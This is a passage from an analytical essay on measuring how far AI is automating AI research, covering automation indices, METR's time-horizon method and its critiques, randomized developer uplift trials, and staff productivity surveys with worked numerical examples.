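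One remedy is to draw up a new basket every year and measure both the old and new baskets for the same month. If, hypothetically, AI led 60% of the old basket and 45% of the new one in August 2027, the 15-point gap would show the effect of changing the list. The old basket would measure progress up to that month, and the new one from then on. Anthropic labels the current index v2026.07, which at least makes it easy to tell later versions apart. New weights could be necessary even if the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow down, and moving many researchers from training new models to safety work would immediately make July's weights out of date.

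### Success on open-ended tasks

Tasks can also be grouped by how much of the work a person has specified in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* groups tasks by how open-ended they are, and reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. This result is relevant to a common objection to measures of automation, that AI does well only when someone has already made a vague problem precise.

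According to the index, Claude led only 12% of the work in the same month. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The success rate covers only tasks people gave to Claude, and people tend to hand over work they expect to go well. The index also covers work nobody hands over. If staff never ask Claude to choose the company's research priorities, for example, that lowers the share of work Claude leads but doesn't affect its success rate.

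The success rate also depends on who decides what counts as open-ended. A request to find out why a model's error rate jumped overnight leaves the method open, but the jump has a definite cause, and everyone will know when the agent has found it. A request to decide whether a line of research is worth continuing also leaves the standard of success open. Both requests could reasonably be called open-ended, but the second is much closer to the work that people still keep for themselves.

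If the open-ended group contains both kinds, the overall rate is a poor guide to Claude's success on the harder kind. Suppose Claude succeeds at 90% of the tasks where only the method is open and 40% of those where the goal is open too. If the first kind makes up 72% of the group, the overall rate is 76%. If staff then become more ambitious and the two kinds become equally common, the rate drops to 65%, although Claude is as good at each kind as before.

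The people who make the requests would know best how much they left open, but their standards change. A task that seemed vague in 2025 may seem routine to someone who has since watched agents do it fifty times. A model that classifies transcripts can apply the same rules every month, but it has access only to the request. A researcher may have spent two days narrowing the problem before typing a sentence that looks open-ended. A long, detailed request may be mostly background and leave the hard decision to the agent.

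Success is also harder to judge on these tasks. An agent that passes a test has probably done what the person wanted, but when an agent recommends abandoning a project, it may take months to learn whether that was right. Until then, people can mistake a plausible argument for a good decision. A company could make the rate more reliable by having researchers record, before the agent starts, whether the goal, the method or both are open, and what result would count as a failure.

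## Task length in human hours and the METR time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR's time horizon measures difficulty in task-hours, the time a skilled person would need without AI. The horizon is usually the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Hours put models released years apart on one scale, and they mean more to most people than a benchmark score. For several reasons, a 16-hour horizon does not mean that two days of work no longer need a person, though the unit makes it easy to read that way.

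### Timing people and fitting a curve

The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and clear criteria that a program can check. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so times of two and eight hours would give a length of four hours. An agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

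METR fits a curve to each model's results. The probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p*(*t*) = σ(*β*(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the expression inside σ is zero when *t* equals *h*, and σ(0) is one half. The slope, *β*, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which makes *β* about 1.44 times as large.)

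Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. Halving 16 hours twice gives four hours, so the probability of success on a four-hour task is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the expression inside σ equals 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. That takes 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings, which reduces 16 hours to 3.2. The same model would succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks.

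A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks, some of which the model may complete on every attempt and others on none. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

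### Results since March 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days with the old ones. The models behind the two trends were mostly the same, so changing the tasks was enough to shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. The estimated horizons for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range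 of difficulty. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days.

By then, few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It estimated the model's horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the rate since 2023.

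In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

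Critics have objected to the wide intervals since before that update. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously more capable. However, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise all of their horizons.

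### Choices that move the number

The success rate METR requires affects the time horizon more than any statistical detail does. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in the spring of 2026, but its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. For the invented model above, the formula would put the 99% horizon below five minutes. Nobody can check such a figure with the present tasks. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

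Another choice is whose hours to count. METR times people who have never seen the code before, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already works on the project would be faster. If they needed a third of the time, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to a little over five of their hours. A company that wants to know how much of its researchers' time AI could replace should use the shorter times, since those are the hours it would save.

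Many of the human times are estimates, including those for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. In a March 2026 note, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times, because some are in that group only because someone overestimated them. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models. Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, since a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

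The shape of the curve can give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. METR's curve can fit these failures only by flattening, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

The table shows how much several changes would move 50% horizons. The last row comes from ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the others come from METR's March 2026 note.

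| Change | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fixing a mistake in how METR fitted the curve | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
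| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

METR has made the first correction. Most of the other changes would keep a model's estimate within its published interval. METR thinks the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the set, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold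 increases.

A trend that starts in 2023 includes this easy stretch, because GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. Yet growth didn't slow once models were past that stretch. The horizon rose from two hours for o3 in April 2025 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four months.

### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but the people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR found in follow-up work that agents score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. This matters for forecasts because AI companies need code they can use, and someone has to fix or reject code that only passes the tests.

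Even a moderate rejection rate would greatly shorten the horizon. Suppose that maintainers rejected a quarter of the passing solutions, regardless of task length. The invented model's 50% horizon would drop from 16 hours to about 7, because the model would have to pass the tests two thirds of the time for half of its work to be acceptable. If maintainers rejected half, the model would have no 50% horizon, since fewer than half of its attempts would be acceptable even on the easiest tasks.

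Rejection could also become more or less common as tasks get longer. A long change gives an agent more chances to write something a maintainer dislikes, which would make the curve steeper as well as lower. But many rejected solutions may need only small repairs. Measuring how long a human needs to make each solution acceptable would distinguish these cases better than a second pass-or-fail score.

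### Tasks that take weeks or need judgment

When models have mastered the existing tasks, the obvious remedy is to add longer ones, but very long tasks may differ in kind from short ones. METR counts work as a single task only if people can't trivially split it up. It therefore treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

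In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that most projects lasting months or years can be split into smaller tasks. Debugging one failing test depends on remembering every earlier step, but a team can divide a month of work among several people. If all long projects could be split this way, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

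A forecaster who expects AI to carry out year-long projects only once its time horizon reaches one year could therefore predict too late a date. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. A project that takes 1,000 hours of work but that a team could finish in 100 would then count as 100 hours, which is closer to the time needed for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

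Task length is also a poor guide to how well AI handles work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

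For hard-to-verify tasks, METR compares the models' work with the standard METR staff would expect. Models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". That is considerable progress, but it doesn't give forecasters a doubling time, and there are few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters' most precise trend therefore covers the work that is easiest to check, and they have hardly any trend for the judgment that much of research depends on.

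### What a horizon does not measure

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a main contributor to the original paper, published a list of common misreadings. One is to think the horizon measures how long agents run, rather than how long the tasks take humans. Another is to assume the horizon is the same for every kind of work. On tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

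Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty within programming. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, so Kwa would have expected models to do worse on the expensive jobs and doesn't know why they didn't.

A horizon of *X* hours doesn't mean that people can hand every shorter task to an AI agent. Some work is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to notice. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent might need help half as often, but its remaining failures would probably be more complex and take a person longer to fix.

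Converting a horizon into a share of research work requires knowing how researchers' hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. The example below uses two invented companies and the model with a slope of 0.6.

| Length of task | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 32-hour horizon | Share of hours at company A | Share of hours at company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 95% | 40% | 10% |
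| 4 hours | 77% | 86% | 30% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 35% | 10% | 40% |

With a 16-hour horizon, the model would complete tasks that make up 72% of the hours at company A and 49% at company B. Doubling the horizon would raise these shares to 80% and 60%. The difference between the companies comes entirely from how they divide their time. These figures assume that research tasks are like METR's, that staff try AI on everything, and that checking and repairing its work takes no time.

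No AI company seems to have published this distribution. OpenAI comes closest, since it sorts agent sessions by estimated human time and reports how its researchers spend their time. But the sessions cover only work that people gave to agents. If researchers worked on most of their 64-hour problems themselves, the sessions would include few long tasks even at a company like B.

A company could collect the missing data by sampling its researchers' projects and recording the length of each task, including tasks nobody gave to AI. To estimate uplift, it would also need to know how long people spend writing requests, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves. Kwa suggests using screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools for this.

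### Success in real research sessions

OpenAI has data on tasks that its researchers gave to agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier sorted the tasks by the time a person would have needed, and success rates generally rose across several groups of task lengths. These records are the source of the first section's figure that a person intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

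OpenAI meant the hours a person would need, but Fortune described the tasks as ones that "took agents between four and eight hours". Agents tend to be several times faster than people, so they may have finished many of these tasks in an hour or two.

METR's agents get no help during a task, so their scores aren't comparable to the share of real tasks that agents complete with help. If agents succeeded at 80% of the four- to eight-hour tasks, for example, and a person intervened in half of those successes, only 40% of the tasks would have succeeded unaided. Some of the assisted successes might not have needed help, because researchers can also step in to save time or because they've changed their minds. OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show exactly how often help was necessary. It also counts a one-sentence correction the same as an afternoon of repairs, as does Google DeepMind's figure for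 code changes.

OpenAI's 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours comes closer to METR's test because it counts only tasks that agents finished without help. The invented model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 77% to 86% of two- to four-hour tasks. With the same slope, a 46% success rate would correspond to a horizon of about two and a half hours, compared with roughly a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's agents did not all run on that model and a classifier estimated the human time for each task.

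The kind of work also makes a large difference. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If the tasks were equally long, and again assuming a slope of 0.6, this gap would be as large as the effect of making a task 16 times as long. An average horizon for "AI research" would hide this difference, and it would change whenever researchers gave agents a different mix of work.

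OpenAI's records have their own bias, because they leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Many of these are probably open-ended, so the success rate may be too high to represent all the tasks researchers give agents. These tasks might also be harder than the average research task, if researchers do the quickest ones themselves.

### Level and trend

Much of this evidence supports the objection that METR's tasks are too tidy, so the time horizon overstates the length of real tasks that agents can complete. The 2025 paper rated tasks for 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals, and agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR's longer tasks had an average of 3.2 of these features, whereas writing a good research paper might have between 9 and 15.

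Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. According to Faisal, Naam calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, METR's trend would imply horizons of roughly nine hours (33 times as long) and six hours (41 times as long). Naam inferred these longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and METR didn't measure them.

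An 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap between real work and benchmarks. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, while METR checks that its tasks can be done. If 15% of requests were impossible, the invented model's 80% horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, but its 50% horizon would fall only from 16 hours to about 11. Some of the gap may therefore come from impossible requests rather than the agents' limitations.

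Kwa replies to doubts about the level of METR's time horizon that the rate of growth matters more than any one model's horizon. If the horizon for real work were always 33 times shorter than METR's but grew at the same rate, it would be about five doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of a year and a half, much less than the amount by which forecasters disagree.

The rate is also less sensitive to the details of the method. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its 16-hour tasks take only eight, models that went from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would have achieved three doublings instead of four,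 so the doubling time would be a third longer than it seemed. METR can't rule this out while most long tasks have only estimated times.

The reply also depends on real work improving as fast as METR's tasks. In the 2025 paper, performance on messier tasks improved at a similar rate, but few of those tasks were as messy as research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. The two rates could plausibly differ because companies can train models on large numbers of automatically checkable tasks. If real-work horizons doubled only half as fast, they would take three years instead of a year and a half to reach today's benchmark horizons, and the gap would meanwhile widen.

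Naam argues that this is already happening, since OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But METR's trend would have grown only about 2.2-fold in those four months, so the gap between that trend and real work could have tripled only if the real-work horizon had shrunk. Much of the widening must come from forecasts that assume faster growth than METR has measured. Four months is also a short time to compare growth rates, especially while researchers are giving agents harder work. A more convincing test would track agents' unaided success on the same kinds of real research tasks, at the same estimated lengths, for a year or more.

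## Human time saved in controlled trials and staff surveys

To know how much time AI saves, a company must count the hours its people still spend as well as task-hours. Uplift in human time is the hours some work would take people without AI, divided by the hours it takes the same people with AI. In the first section's invented project, the uplift is 80 hours divided by 44, or about 1.8. An uplift below 1 means that AI slows people down.

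Nobody can observe how long the same piece of work takes a researcher both with and without AI, because a researcher who has solved a problem with AI can't solve it again from scratch. Comparing different pieces of work doesn't help if people choose when to use AI. For example, if developers used AI for routine fixes that take an hour either way and did four-hour redesigns by hand, their AI-assisted tasks would take a quarter as long as the others, even though AI had saved them no time.

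Random assignment solves this problem. When a coin toss decides whether a developer may use AI for each task, the two groups of tasks should be equally hard on average. If completion times then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from access to AI.

### A slowdown in early 2025

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real issues in large open-source projects. The developers knew these projects unusually well, having contributed to them for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

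Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, an uplift of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by roughly 40%.

METR looked for explanations in many hours of screen recordings. Developers often knew the solution already, so explaining the problem to the AI could take longer than typing the code. They also had to check and fix the AI's code, and some kept using AI where it wasn't helping because they expected it to help. Becker adds that tasks depend on one another. If AI can speed up task A but can't do task B, and B requires knowing how A was done, a developer may save time by doing both without AI.

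This result is now out of date as a measure of AI's effect on productivity. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while the best current models can complete tasks that take a person about a week. The developers' misjudgement still matters because most later figures for uplift inside AI companies rely on people's own estimates.

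### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of developers. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom were also in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why METR considers the results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial and developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
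|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero. But the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because developers increasingly refused to take part in a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

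Withholding even one task from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves if that task is long enough. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. If the developer submits only the ten short tasks, the measured uplift is 1.04. With the long task included, work that would take 40 hours without AI takes 21.2, an uplift of 1.9. METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, but in this example the developer withholds only one task in eleven.

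Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers tended to abandon the longest tasks, the ones they completed would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. It calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect had grown since early 2025.

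Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to report how long each task took. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the two groups. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

These problems get worse as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI costs $1,000 in one group and $100 in the other. Assigning AI by developer instead of by task would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks. But those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up entirely, so even more people might refuse, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

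### One task and two models

Researchers can prevent people from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that did this and let everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further for a particular purpose.

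Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The script's running time provides a common measure of quality, which the earlier trials lacked. Counting only active human time also avoids having to decide how to treat hours when an agent works alone.

The 1.8 compares a newer model with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. The total uplift over working without AI would be 1.8 multiplied by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, the total would be 3.6. If it slowed them slightly, with an uplift of 0.9, the total would be about 1.6.

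METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and its predecessor, and so track the growth of uplift without a group that works by hand. But any errors would multiply, so if each of five successive comparisons were 10% too high, the combined figure would be 61% too high.

The result also may not apply to other research tasks. Making code run faster has a clear score, and models have become very good at it even without help. In a similar test at Anthropic, models had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. A better model might help much less with choosing which experiment to run.

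The speed-up also depends on the length of the session. People often find the largest improvements first, so the Opus 4.6 group could have come close to its final result well before the eight hours were up. If so, the speed-up in reaching slightly lower performance could be much smaller than 1.8, because the last few hours would have added little progress.

### What staff report

Surveys cost much less than trials and can cover work that is hard to test in an experiment. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported an average productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. By March 2026, the median respondent in the company's poll of 130 research staff reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Some of the increase presumably reflects better models. But the rise from 1.5 times to 4 times isn't a reliable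 growth rate, because the two surveys asked different groups and one figure is an average while the other is a median.

Outsiders have doubted the fourfold figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for a third party to survey or interview employees and managers, preferably those who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. Kwa (2026) instead tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Kwa argues that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that can't settle the matter because it concerns the pace of progress, not people's output.

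METR's first trial gives some idea of how far off self-reports can be. The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. There is more than one way to apply this error to a reported fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift means 75% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36% less time, an uplift of 1.6. Alternatively, the developers thought their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by that factor gives 2.7. Neither correction is reliable, since the people, tools and work were different, but both leave a substantial speed-up.

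Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

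Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could examine published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. That knowledge could have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

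Respondents' willingness to pay for AI is another check. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access to AI tools for that month, which suggests that people find them very useful. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

An earlier Anthropic survey had only 16 respondents and is easy to confuse with the poll of 130. Its key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied on the answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raised several objections:

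- The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer.
- The survey's title and wording might have encouraged people to understate what the model could do.
- Anthropic followed up with five people whose answers implied a more capable model, which could have pushed the results in one direction.

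METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but based on other evidence. It classed the small sample as a minor issue and doubts about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work as a significant one. Surveying 130 people instead of 16 reduces random error but does not correct a misperception that most of them share.

### Uplift depends on which tasks count

People who measured their time perfectly could still report very different uplifts. Suppose AI cuts task X from 10 hours to 1 and leaves task Y at 10 hours. A researcher who used to do one of each in 20 hours now needs 11, so the uplift is 20/11, or about 1.8.

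But the researcher may well do more of X now that it takes so little time. Ten of X and one of Y also take 20 hours with AI, and would have taken 110 hours without it, so the uplift is 110/20, or 5.5. Both calculations are correct, and the AI is equally good in both.

METR (2026) calls the first figure uplift on old tasks and the second uplift on new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give general formulas, which in slightly simpler notation are:

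uplift on old tasks = Σ*t*₀*n*₀ / Σ*t*₁*n*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ*t*₀*n*₁ / Σ*t*₁*n*₁

Here *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the hours that a kind of task takes without and with AI, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are how many of those tasks the person did before and after getting AI. The symbol Σ means the sum over all kinds of tasks.

The gain in value normally lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. The first is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The second is too high because it counts each of the ten X tasks as worth 10 hours of work, although the researcher used to think only one of them was worth that much time.

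The exact gain depends on how much the extra X tasks are worth. METR illustrates this by calculating the value of the work as the square root of the number of X tasks multiplied by the number of Y tasks, or √(X × Y). One of each is then worth 1, and ten X tasks and one Y task are worth √10, so the researcher's output would be worth about 3.2 times as much as before. If X and Y were useful only in pairs, like an experiment and its write-up, the extra X tasks would be worthless. The researcher would do better to keep doing equal numbers of both, and the output would be worth only 1.8 times as much as before.

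This ordering assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People who make this mistake could move towards tasks on which AI slows them down, and their uplift could then be lower on new tasks than on old ones.

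### Tasks worth doing only because they are cheap

Time saved can greatly overstate the value gained from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill mention that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but this person had hardly built any before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much.

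A few such tasks can dominate an estimate. In an example based on METR's survey, someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9, but the person has gained almost nothing if the website isn't important.

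In Anthropic's survey of August 2025, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't otherwise have been done, including nice-to-have dashboards and exploratory projects that would have cost too much by hand. Leaving all such work out of estimates of uplift would be a mistake, because some of it may be very valuable. For example, an exploratory project can lead to a better training method.

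The same problem can arise within a single entry on a task list. METR criticises an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic, who used O\*NET's list of tasks and the time saved in conversations with Claude to calculate a 17% gain in productivity across the economy. The calculation assumes that Claude would speed up work on people's other documents as much as on the ones they bring to it. If people mostly bring documents Claude can write quickly, the estimate will be too high, even though the list contains only old tasks.

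### Which studies measure which uplift

The figures in this section differ partly because they cover different tasks.

| Source | Tasks covered | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Close to old tasks | AI allowed or forbidden | 0.84 |
| METR's trial, late 2025 | Between old and new, without the tasks people withheld | AI allowed or forbidden | 1.04 and 1.22 |
| METR's pilot, 2026 | One fixed task | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | 1.8 |
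| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | Old projects, according to Anthropic | Own estimate, with Mythos Preview or no AI | About 4 |
| METR's survey, speed | New tasks | Own estimate, with or without AI | 3 |
| METR's survey, value | Value of all work | Own estimate, with or without AI | 1.4 to 2 |

In the first trial, AI didn't seem to change which tasks developers did, so the difference between old and new tasks probably mattered little. By the second trial, some developers said they were choosing different kinds of work to take advantage of agents.

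Anthropic's poll is the hardest to classify. Its restriction to projects that staff would have worked on regardless should exclude most Cadillac tasks. But METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI. In the example of X and Y, that misunderstanding alone would turn an uplift of 1.8 into 5.5. Staff could also do more within a project they had already planned, such as by running twenty versions of an experiment instead of two.

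Records of what people do with agents have a similar limitation, because they mostly show new tasks. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, includes a study that used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to look for an upper bound on productivity gains, not a central estimate. Researchers could instead ask employees to list their planned tasks before they learn which AI tools will be available, then measure uplift on those tasks. The result would be closer to uplift on old tasks, though people who already expect to have AI will plan differently.

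METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees themselves. Managers may be better able to judge whether an extra dashboard was worth having, but they still have to imagine what their team would have achieved without AI, which becomes harder as fewer people remember working that way.

The choice of tasks affects trends even more than it affects single estimates. Suppose a better model cuts task X from 1 hour to 6 minutes, while task Y still takes 10 hours. A researcher who continues to spend 10 hours of a 20-hour period on each task now does X 100 times and Y once.

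| Kind of uplift | X takes 1 hour | X takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Value, by the square-root formula | 3.2 | 10 |
| New tasks | 5.5 | 50.5 |

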